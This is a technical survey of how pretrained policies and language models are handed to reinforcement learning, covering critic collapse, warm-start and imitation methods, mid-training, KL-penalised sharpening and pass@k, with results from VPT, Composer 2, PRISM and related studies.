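Silver and Sutton differ on where an agent should learn. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning in "a world built to teach it", and FutureSearch found the company advertising for a "Simulated Universes Engineer". Sutton and Javed's hypothesis implies that no simulated world can be rich enough, so their agent must learn in the real one, where mistakes can do harm and it can't gain experience faster than real time. A pretrained language model initially avoids both problems because it already produces sensible commands often enough to earn some reward.

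## Handing a pretrained policy to reinforcement learning

A pretrained policy can earn its first rewards without relying on chance, but the training that follows can destroy the skills that earned them. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports both effects in the video game Minecraft. The agent saw the screen and chose a mouse and keyboard action 20 times a second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

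### What Minecraft videos were worth

The researchers paid people to play Minecraft and recorded 1,962 hours of their keypresses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the video frames before and after it. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online videos, and a policy learned to imitate the labelled play. The researchers then trained this policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. The agent had ten minutes per game and played about 1.3 million games.

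| Starting policy | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Pretrained on all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Then fine-tuned on early-game videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

No earlier agent had been reported to make a diamond pickaxe. Human players with the same goal and time limit made the pickaxe in 12% of games and found diamonds in 15%, while the agent found diamonds in almost 20%.

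The successful runs included a penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy. Without it, the best starting policy stopped improving after 100,000 games and made only early items such as planks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot skills needed later in the game while practising earlier ones. For example, the videos had shown players smelting iron, but smelting earns no reward until the agent has iron ore and a furnace. Until then, updates that improve log-chopping can overwrite the smelting skill.

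### An untrained critic and two actions

Errors in the critic can also make a pretrained policy collapse as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Actor-critic methods shift the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. A developer who has only the pretrained policy must start the critic from random weights, so its first estimates are arbitrary.

Suppose a robot arm can grip an object, which earns a reward of 1, or push it, which earns 0. The pretrained policy grips 90% of the time. The new critic happens to value gripping at 0 and pushing at 2. If a score $z$ sets the probability of gripping, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, each policy update changes the score by

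$$\Delta z = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{grip}} - Q_{\text{push}}).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the first change is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0-2) = -0.18$, which lowers the probability of gripping from 90% to 88%.

The critic also learns, moving its estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards the reward each time the robot takes that action. But a good policy rarely pushes, so the estimate for pushing, which most needs correcting, gets the least data. The table shows the average course of training, with one action and one policy update per round.

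| Round | Probability of gripping | Estimated value of gripping | Estimated value of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 42% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 22 | 19% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The critic ranks the actions correctly only after the policy has worsened enough that the robot often tries pushing. The policy then recovers. If the developer had kept the policy fixed for the first 70 rounds, the critic would have learned the correct ranking while the robot still gripped 90% of the time.

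Recovery is easy here because the robot still grips in a fifth of its attempts. In a task with hundreds of steps, a policy that has forgotten the early ones may never reach the reward again. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the collapse by training a policy to a medium level and then continuing with a new critic. Performance fell as the policy learned from the untrained critic's inaccurate estimates. They note that a critic must learn from both good and bad experience, and a competent policy produces little bad experience.

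### Actions missing from the old data

If the old critic is available, the developer can keep it, but its estimates may be unreliable in a different way. It has usually learned from a fixed collection of past experience, a practice called offline reinforcement learning. The usual rule moves the estimate for an action towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation, $a'$ the action the policy would choose there, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1. If $a'$ never occurs in the data, $Q(s',a')$ is a guess that nothing corrects. A policy that looks for high values will tend to choose actions that the critic overrates. To prevent this, many offline methods are deliberately pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, pushes down the estimates for actions outside the data.

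The same pessimism does harm once the agent starts acting and encounters those actions. Suppose the next action is worth 10 but the old critic values it at 2. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the current action is 1.98 instead of 9.9. That low estimate then lowers the target for the previous action, and the error spreads backwards through the task. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) call this a "downward spiral" in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*.

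Zhou and colleagues studied this transition by discarding the old data when the agent began to act for itself. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL and another common offline method, IQL, fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. CalQL, which adjusts the scale of its value estimates to prepare for the transition, also fell at first, then recovered but hardly improved on its pretrained level. They call a temporary drop *unlearning* and reserve *forgetting* for damage so severe that further training can hardly repair it. Some unlearning may be unavoidable, since a small change in one action can ruin a long task.

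Keeping the old data in the training mix prevents the collapse, but it makes every update require more computation and can slow later progress. On three tasks, a pretrained CalQL agent that kept the old data learned more slowly than an agent that started from random weights and trained on the same data alongside its own experience. Pretraining had given no visible advantage, so the researchers looked for a better way to use it.

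### Letting the old policy go first

Jump-Start RL uses the old policy to bring a new one close to the reward:

1. The old policy plays the first $h$ steps of each attempt, and the new policy plays the rest.
2. The new policy and its critic train on the resulting experience.
3. When the pair performs well enough, $h$ gets smaller, until the new policy plays the whole task.

For a task that takes 100 steps, the old policy might begin by playing the first 90 steps, then the first 80, then the first 70. At each stage, the new policy has to learn only a short stretch that leads to situations it can already handle.

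A combination lock shows why this helps. If a lock requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, random attempts succeed about once in a million. If the old policy can reach the last step, the new one needs about two attempts to learn that step, then about two more for each earlier step. Uchendu and colleagues prove more generally that the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the task under simple random exploration, but grows only polynomially with a suitable old policy. The old policy may often choose badly, as long as it visits the situations that an ideal policy would visit.

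The benefit was largest when the old policy had learned from little data. The table gives scores out of 100 for a simulated four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze. Both methods began with offline training, then used a million steps of the robot's own experience.

| Earlier experience, in steps | Ordinary fine-tuning with IQL | IQL with Jump-Start RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 |
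| 1,000,000 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, Jump-Start RL reached 91% success. The method it builds on, QT-Opt, reached 0%, and a method designed to use demonstrations reached 33%. With 2,000 demonstrations, all three reached about 93%. Jump-Start RL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a door-opening task with the full dataset, scoring 28.5 against 50.2.

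In the maze results, the new policy started from random weights, so the old one contributed only experience. Copying the old policy's weights too lowered the middle score in the table from 81.5 to 15.8. In a larger maze with a million steps of earlier data, copying them raised the score from 62.9 to 72.2. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that copying tends to help when the earlier data is plentiful and good. Loss of plasticity may explain the harm in the other cases, but they did not test this.

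The order of the stages matters less than the situations the old policy reaches. Choosing $h$ at random for every attempt gave similar final results in the grasping tests, though learning was slower at first. But if the old policy stood still in a maze, the new policy would learn nothing useful until its own turn grew long enough.

### Imitating a teacher, then stopping

Kickstarting uses the old policy as a teacher throughout the task instead of letting it play the first steps. The student acts, and the teacher gives its own action probabilities for the situations the student reaches. Training adds a distillation loss, with the same formula as for language models but summed over actions instead of tokens:

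$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ falls during training, so that the student imitates at first and later follows the rewards alone.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They scored agents as a percentage of human performance, capped at 100. A small teacher had reached 39.7. After 10 billion frames of experience, a larger student with this teacher reached 56.9, and the same network trained from scratch reached 51.9. The student reached 50 after 5.3 billion frames, and the network trained from scratch did so after 8.1 billion. As with model growth, the comparison leaves out the training of the old network, here the teacher, which took 10 billion frames.

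The student's score depended on how quickly the imitation faded. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the student levelled off at 41.2, barely above its teacher. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames gave the best score, 60.8. Starting at 2 and taking 4 billion frames gave 50.3, worse than training from scratch. The score of 56.9 came from an automatic method that trains several agents at once and copies the settings of the better ones, so nobody had to choose a schedule in advance.

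Specialist teachers helped more. With a separate teacher for each task, the student reached 73.8 and needed 9.6 times fewer frames than training from scratch to reach 50. It also learned a game of laser tag against one opponent, which the specialist for that game had failed to learn because the opponent was hard to find and rewards were rare. A teacher for the version with three opponents had learned the skill, and the student was able to use it against one.

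Kickstarting was designed for students that have an explicit policy. Agarwal and colleagues looked at a harder case, in which the student learns only action values and derives its policy from them. Their method, QDagger, adds a stage before the student acts:

1. The student trains on the teacher's recorded experience with two losses. One moves its values towards the usual targets, and the other makes its action probabilities match the teacher's.
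2. The student then acts for itself and trains with the same two losses on its own experience.
3. The weight of the imitation loss falls to zero, and the student continues with the value loss alone.

"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" tested QDagger on ten Atari games. The teacher had trained for 400 million frames. The student trained for 10 million, with the teacher's help for only the first 6 million. QDagger was the only method whose typical score passed the teacher's, and it beat the teacher in 75% of runs. A student trained from scratch reached about 39% of the teacher's score.

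The other methods did less well in this test. Kickstarted students got worse once the imitation stopped. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that values trained on a mixture of imitation and reward are inconsistent with values trained on reward alone. The drop was most severe when each target used only one real reward before relying on the critic's estimate. With three real rewards, students recovered quickly. Jump-Start RL, which had succeeded in mazes and grasping, did no better here than training from scratch, perhaps because the student never visited many of the situations its guide had reached.

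Copying a teacher's weights can work better than QDagger. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons, a QDagger student with a redesigned network surpassed its teacher, but fine-tuning the teacher's own network worked better still. The teacher had trained over a wider region than the simulator covers, so its weights probably held knowledge that the student did not learn by imitation. For the first 10 million steps of a simulated running task, the student outperformed an identical network trained from scratch. After that, the two performed about equally.

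### Five thousand steps before the first update

Warm-Start RL (WSRL), the method of Zhou and colleagues, copies both the policy and the critic and discards the old data. It first runs the policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the results. It then starts training with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, without pessimism or a requirement to stay near old behaviour. The algorithm makes four updates per step of experience and uses ten critics to limit overestimation.

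Like the 70 rounds in the gripping example, the 5,000 steps give the critic data about what the policy does before an update can change it. Without them, results were worse or much more erratic in three environments. Replacing them with an equal number of steps from the old dataset also worked less well, so the benefit comes from fresh data and not just from having stored data.

WSRL learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods on most of seven tasks in which no method could keep the old data. Its scores still dipped at the start but recovered quickly. Jump-Start RL came closest, matching WSRL on tasks with a simulated hand but doing much worse in mazes and kitchens. Copying the critic helped mainly in the mazes, where the earlier data covered a wide range of behaviour. WSRL also matched or beat methods that kept all the old data, which suggests that storing it is often unnecessary.

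### Which part fails

WSRL is based on the view that an old critic is worth keeping if fresh data can correct it. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for discarding it. Most offline datasets for hard tasks contain many failures and few successes, so a critic trained on them learns low values. Their method pretrains only a policy, purely by imitation, then creates a new critic and trains it on the old data for 0.5% of the total training steps before the agent acts.

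On a puzzle task, this raised one algorithm's final success rate from less than 0.4 to about 0.7. It also clearly improved results in stacking three cubes, but most results on three tasks with human demonstrations were about the same. During fine-tuning on the cube task, the new critic's average estimate rose quickly while the old critic's stayed low.

For most algorithms, a better starting policy could explain some of the gain, because the conventional policy learned partly from the old critic during pretraining, while the new one learned only by imitation. QC is a cleaner test because it never uses the critic to train its policy. Its gains were smaller, though still visible on the puzzle and the three cubes. The method also keeps the old dataset throughout, so a developer who has lost access to that data can't use the method.

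*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies a failure in the policy. Many offline methods train the policy partly to imitate the actions in the data, which keeps it away from untested actions. If this imitation continues without the old data, the policy starts imitating its own recent actions. Early experience is narrow, so the policy loses behaviours it hasn't used recently. It becomes more repetitive, which narrows the next batch of experience further, and the critic gradually loses the variety it needs to tell good situations from bad ones.

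Their remedy is to stop the imitation and freeze the part of the policy that learned from the old data. In the simplest version, the frozen network proposes several actions, and a critic that is still learning picks the best. The table shows how success rates after a million steps vary with when the imitation stopped.

| Imitation stops after | Moving two cubes | Four-legged robot with a ball |
|---|---|---|
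| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Neither making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger nor resetting the optimiser's running averages prevented the collapse. Freezing worked only with policies that can propose several distinct actions in the same situation. If some earlier players passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, such a policy can suggest either side. A simple Gaussian policy spreads its choices around one average, so it may suggest going straight into the obstacle. With Gaussian policies, performance collapsed even when the imitation stopped. A frozen network also can't learn to propose new kinds of action, which would matter if the environment changed.

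The evidence supports both explanations. WSRL's training algorithm has no imitation loss, yet skipping its initial data collection still did harm, so the critic can cause problems even without imitation. Islam and colleagues also gave their agents 25,000 steps of fresh data from the pretrained policy before training. This stopped success from falling to near zero, but agents that kept imitating still did much worse than those that stopped, so correcting the critic does not fix the policy's problem.

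Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, decide whether to protect the pretrained policy or the old dataset by comparing their average rewards. If the policy is clearly better, they predict that methods centred on it, such as collecting fresh data first, will work best. If the dataset is better, they recommend mixing it into training. They tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three pretraining methods.

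| Before fine-tuning | Policy-centred methods won | No clear difference | Data-centred methods won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than data | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than data | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings. Always choosing a policy-centred method would have been right in 27, and always choosing a data-centred one in 25, so comparing the policy with the data helps in choosing a method. The rule works poorly when the two are about equal, but the wrong choice usually makes little difference there. When the policy was worse than the data, resetting the network to random weights and training with the old data beat keeping the pretrained weights in 13 of 23 settings.

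The average reward is a crude measure, since a dataset with a few excellent attempts and many failures can have the same average as one full of mediocre attempts. But it is available before fine-tuning begins, and it predicted the winner better than the critic's values, which were right in only 51% of settings.

### Reading the training curves

A falling reward curve shows that something is wrong but not which part is failing. The critic's error on new experience is no more informative. In the kitchen tests of Zhou and colleagues, it stayed small while the error on the old data grew, so a developer watching only the usual training loss would have seen nothing unusual. A developer can detect this growth by measuring the critic's error on a saved sample of the old data, even if the agent no longer trains on it.

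When the critic fails, the average value estimate drops sharply at the start of fine-tuning and the error on the old sample rises. Li, Ni and colleagues compared two representative runs that collected fresh data first. In the run whose policy was better than the dataset, the error peaked near 100 and the values stayed stable. The other run had a policy worse than the dataset, and its error passed 1,000 within 100,000 steps as the values diverged. These numbers depend on the size of the rewards, so the trend is more useful than any fixed threshold.

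In the kind of policy failure that Islam and colleagues describe, the policy gets sharply worse at predicting the actions in the old sample within the first 100,000 steps. It also proposes a narrower range of actions for the same situation. Because the narrower experience later damages the critic, both the policy and the critic can look broken by the end of a run. Seeing which failed first requires measurements from the first few thousand steps onwards.

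| Pattern in the curves | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Values plunge and reward drops as soon as updates begin | Critic not adjusted to the new experience | Collect data with the policy unchanged before updating |
| Errors on old actions rise and variety shrinks before the critic gets worse | Policy imitating its own recent behaviour | Stop the imitation and freeze a policy that can propose varied actions |
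| Reward levels off near the teacher's | Imitation too strong for too long | Lower its weight sooner |
| Reward drops when the teacher's influence ends | Values still depend on imitation | Train on the teacher's data first and use several real rewards per target |
| Reward rises, then stalls early in a long task | Loss of skills that had not yet earned rewards | Penalise drift from the pretrained policy |

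Several of these patterns can occur in the same run, so it is useful to check the cause with a short experiment. The developer can restart from the pretrained weights and change only one thing, either collecting 5,000 steps before the first update or switching off the imitation loss. If the early drop disappears, the setting that was changed was at least part of the cause.

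## From language model to agent: what later training adds

The policies in those tests had already learned to act in the environment where reinforcement learning continued, whereas a base language model has mostly learned to predict text. Turning a language model into an agent usually takes continued pretraining on relevant data, followed by reinforcement learning. Cursor documented both stages for Composer 2, the coding agent it released in March 2026.

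### Composer 2 from base model to agent

Cursor considered DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, all open models, as its base. It tested how well each model answered factual questions about programming, reconstructed a file after many edits, and predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored tests of agent skill because reinforcement learning can change that skill so much that early scores predict little. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on the factual questions, at 83.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, partly because it ran efficiently on the company's infrastructure.

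In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a mixture of mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with passages of 256,000 tokens and then a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether continued pretraining helps reinforcement learning, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with different amounts of it and the same later stages. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's code earned higher rewards. Because the experiment used only three versions of one model, it shows the direction of the effect but not its size for Kimi K2.5.

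For reinforcement learning, Cursor ran the model in close copies of its users' working environment, where it could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The group average replaces the critic, so a badly initialized critic can't harm the policy. But if all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

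Cursor rewarded the model for more than writing working code. During training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviours and occasionally added rewards to correct them. It also penalised effort, and the penalty rose steeply over the first few steps and more slowly after that, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly but keep working on hard ones.

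The table compares Composer 2 with its base model. CursorBench contains real requests from Cursor's engineers, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual contains reported problems in open-source projects. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor ran it | Kimi K2.5, its developer's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
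| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 as measured by Cursor, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. The two Kimi scores probably differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Composer 2 trained in Cursor's harness and Kimi K2.5 did not, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with those tools. The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, the test most like the training tasks. Cursor published no scores for the model after continued pretraining but before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed to that gain.

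### What the middle stage contributes

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the two stages separately in *PRISM*. They mid-trained seven open base models with 3 to 24 billion weights, each on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, including worked solutions. The table shows three of these models, with scores averaged over mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
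|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion weights | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite-3.3, 8 billion weights | 11.2 | 29.5 | 40.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

Mid-training gave the larger gain in all three, even though the last column reports the best-scoring checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Skipping mid-training gave worse results than the table might suggest. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to four base models, three stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Without mid-training, Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics than it did with both stages.

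However, that comparison favoured the mid-trained models. Mid-trained Granite had solved each of the mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning exactly once in 16 attempts. Those problems were probably out of reach for most base models, which might have learned more from easier ones.

Science data helped Granite more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. With no science data in either stage, the model scored 35.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Adding science data only to reinforcement learning raised the score to 35.7%, while adding it only to mid-training raised it to 52.9%.

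Mid-training also changed the network far more than reinforcement learning did. It changed over 90% of Granite's weights by more than 1%, compared with about 4% for reinforcement learning. Relative to the size of the weights, the change from mid-training was about 580 times larger. Cursor's updates to its trillion-weight model were also small enough to compress to a few gigabytes each. Reinforcement learning changed the same parts of the network by about the same amount whether it started from the base model or the mid-trained one. The amount of change therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning worked so much better after mid-training.

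Runwal and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the weights of Granite's base and mid-trained models, and then between those of the mid-trained and final models. The share of mathematics problems solved rose from 17% for the base model to 76% for the mid-trained model and 80% for the final one, with no sharp drop in between. Networks in the same loss basin behave this way, so Granite may have stayed in the basin that pretraining reached, even though most of its weights changed.

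Mid-training, which used passages of only 8,000 tokens, also lowered Granite's score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens from 59.1 to 6.5, a serious loss for an agent that has to read a large codebase. Averaging 15% of the base model's weights back in and then training briefly on long texts raised the score to 42.2.

### Mid-training for coding agents

PRISM tested the models on questions with short answers or small programs. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software, using NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. About 41% of the data for this stage was code changes from public projects, with the discussion around them, and 20% was whole repositories. Another 20% repeated earlier pretraining data to limit forgetting, and 10% was records of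 agents at work. They then fine-tuned models with and without this stage on the same 100 billion tokens of agent examples.

After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, a model with 30 billion weights improved from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. On another test, the share of its attempts that failed because it ran out of context fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. A model with 120 billion weights improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, the hardest test, but lost one or two points on two others. Each comparison was a single run, and repeat evaluations of DeepSWE vary by about two points.

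The size of the improvement depended on the harness. In OpenHands, which the researchers used for their main tests, mid-training on 100 billion tokens raised the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 points. In five other harnesses, it raised the score by 6.7 to 19 points.

Most of the gain came from the agent records. Without them, mid-training on 100 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Verified score by only 0.8 points. Training the model to predict its tools' output as well as its own actions lowered the score by about 10 points, perhaps because file dumps and error logs are long and noisy. Since the later fine-tuning also used agent records, mid-training may have worked partly as extra fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether spending the same tokens on longer fine-tuning or pretraining would have worked as well.

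Singhal and colleagues also found that a base model's loss on code did not reliably predict its score after fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Cursor's experiment, but Cursor compared different amounts of the same training, while Singhal and colleagues wanted a measure for choosing between training recipes. Loss may be a good guide to how much additional training helps but a poor one for choosing a recipe.

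None of these scores show that mid-training makes reinforcement learning more effective for coding agents. The only test of this ran for 20 updates with a single random seed, and neither model improved. The mid-trained model went from 63.2% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the other model went from 61.2% to 60.4%. Singhal and colleagues conclude only that the early part of reinforcement learning did not erase the mid-trained model's lead.

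Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closer to a fair test by dividing a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Their models had only 100 million weights and solved artificial arithmetic problems. Using both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the budget on mid-training worked best for problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while giving reinforcement learning a larger share worked better for much harder problems.

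### The penalty for drifting

Composer 2, like the Minecraft agent, trained with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. This penalty makes it possible to calculate how much the starting model matters. Let $p_0(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of a behaviour $y$, such as writing a particular program, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. Training looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

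The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $b$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to $y$ improves it at the rate $r(y) - b\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} - b$, so this rate must be the same for every behaviour. Solving for $p(y)$, and scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, gives

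$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{\sum_z p_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/b}}.$$

*KARL* (2026), a report from the company Databricks on training search agents, builds its training method on this formula.

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $b = 0.2$. The formula multiplies the successful behaviour's probability by $e^5 \approx 148$ before rescaling. If that probability starts at 1%, it becomes $1.48/(1.48+0.99)$, or 60%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer behaviours and a weaker penalty.

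| Starting probability | Best policy, $b = 0.2$ | Best policy, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

A developer can also repeat the process. *KARL* replaces the reference policy with the newly trained one after each round, for up to three rounds. With $b = 0.2$, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability would in theory reach 2.2% after two rounds and 77% after three, while a behaviour that starts at zero would stay there.

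In practice, training has to find the best policy by sampling. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the first success takes about 62,500 groups on average, and the model learns nothing from the groups without one. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has the same effect. Whether a behaviour lies within a model's support therefore depends on how many attempts the developer can run.

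The penalty also has to be estimated from samples, because there are too many possible programs to sum over. For a sample $y$ from the current policy $p$, let $\rho = p_0(y)/p(y)$, where $p_0$ is the reference policy. Many open-source packages average $(\rho - 1) - \ln\rho$, which varies little while the policies are close. Cursor averages $-\ln\rho$ instead, because the usual estimate varies extremely widely once the policies move apart. If a sample is 1,000 times more likely under the reference policy, the usual estimate is 992, which can dominate the average, while Cursor's is −6.9.

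The formula also implies that two behaviours with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose one in 10,000 of a base model's working programs contains a particular security flaw, and the reward checks only whether a program works. The best policy writes more working programs, but one in 10,000 of them still contains the flaw.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning can do more than make existing behaviour more frequent. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$.

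A base model might have a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. Its pass@1 is 4%, but its pass@128 is 80%. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, while its pass@128 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the number of problems it can ever solve has fallen from 80 to 60.

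*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics and coding. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the trained models led at pass@1, but their lead shrank as $k$ rose to values such as 128. Given enough attempts, the base models found many of the same solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, raising the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce.

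Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. On four-option questions, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in a sample of the base models' correct answers.

### Gains at larger k

Cursor found no trade-off between Composer 2's average score and its best score among several attempts. Both rose during reinforcement learning. *KARL* reports the same for a search agent. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by searching large document collections. The model tried each of several thousand artificial questions eight times, and the researchers left out of training the questions it always or never answered correctly.

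In one experiment, the agent wrote short biomedical reports and could earn partial credit. After three rounds of training, its average score on a single attempt matched the base model's best score in eight attempts, and its best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16.

Another experiment sorted questions by the results of 16 attempts. After training, the agent solved 37.2% of the previously unsolved questions at least once. None of these had been used in training, so the improvement must have come from practice on other questions. The formula for the best policy does not account for this effect because it treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them.

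Some of the 37.2% may be due to luck. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. In another 16 attempts, with no training in between, it would have a 56% chance of solving the question at least once. A second set of attempts by the base model would show how much of the improvement came from training. The same uncertainty applies to the progress Runwal and colleagues report on coding problems that mid-trained Granite had failed to solve in 16 attempts.

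Sharpening alone can raise pass@$k$ at large $k$, though *KARL* treats such a rise as evidence that training did more than sharpen. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@128 is 12%. With a reward of 1 and $b = 0.2$, the formula raises the success rate to 13% and pass@128 to almost 100%, using only solutions the base model already produced. To show that an ability is new, an experimenter would need to sample the base model far more than 16 or 128 times.

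The formula also implies that ideal sharpening never lowers pass@k, because it raises the chance of success on every problem the model can sometimes solve. Any fall in pass@k must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that making one kind of solution more likely makes others less likely, because the same weights produce them all.

### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suspected that sharpening depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies, and first trained others on worked solutions to the same questions.

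On grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the pass@1 of a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%, and its pass@32 also rose substantially. When fine-tuning on worked solutions came first, the fine-tuning produced the large rise in pass@32. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to solve these questions from fine-tuning, so it had little left to discover.

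The result has some weaknesses. Among copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude them. The base copies needed eight examples in the prompt to answer in the right format, while the further-trained copies had been rewarded for formatting, so that reward may account for some of the early gain. Finally, 32 attempts are too few to test a claim about what happens at 128.

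Reinforcement learning helped less on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made its gains much larger. A model with four times as many weights scored better both before and after reinforcement learning, but did not gain more from it.

### Problems at the edge of ability

Zhang and colleagues generated all the training data, so they could check what their models had seen. Each problem was a short story, for example about animals in a zoo, and its difficulty was the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

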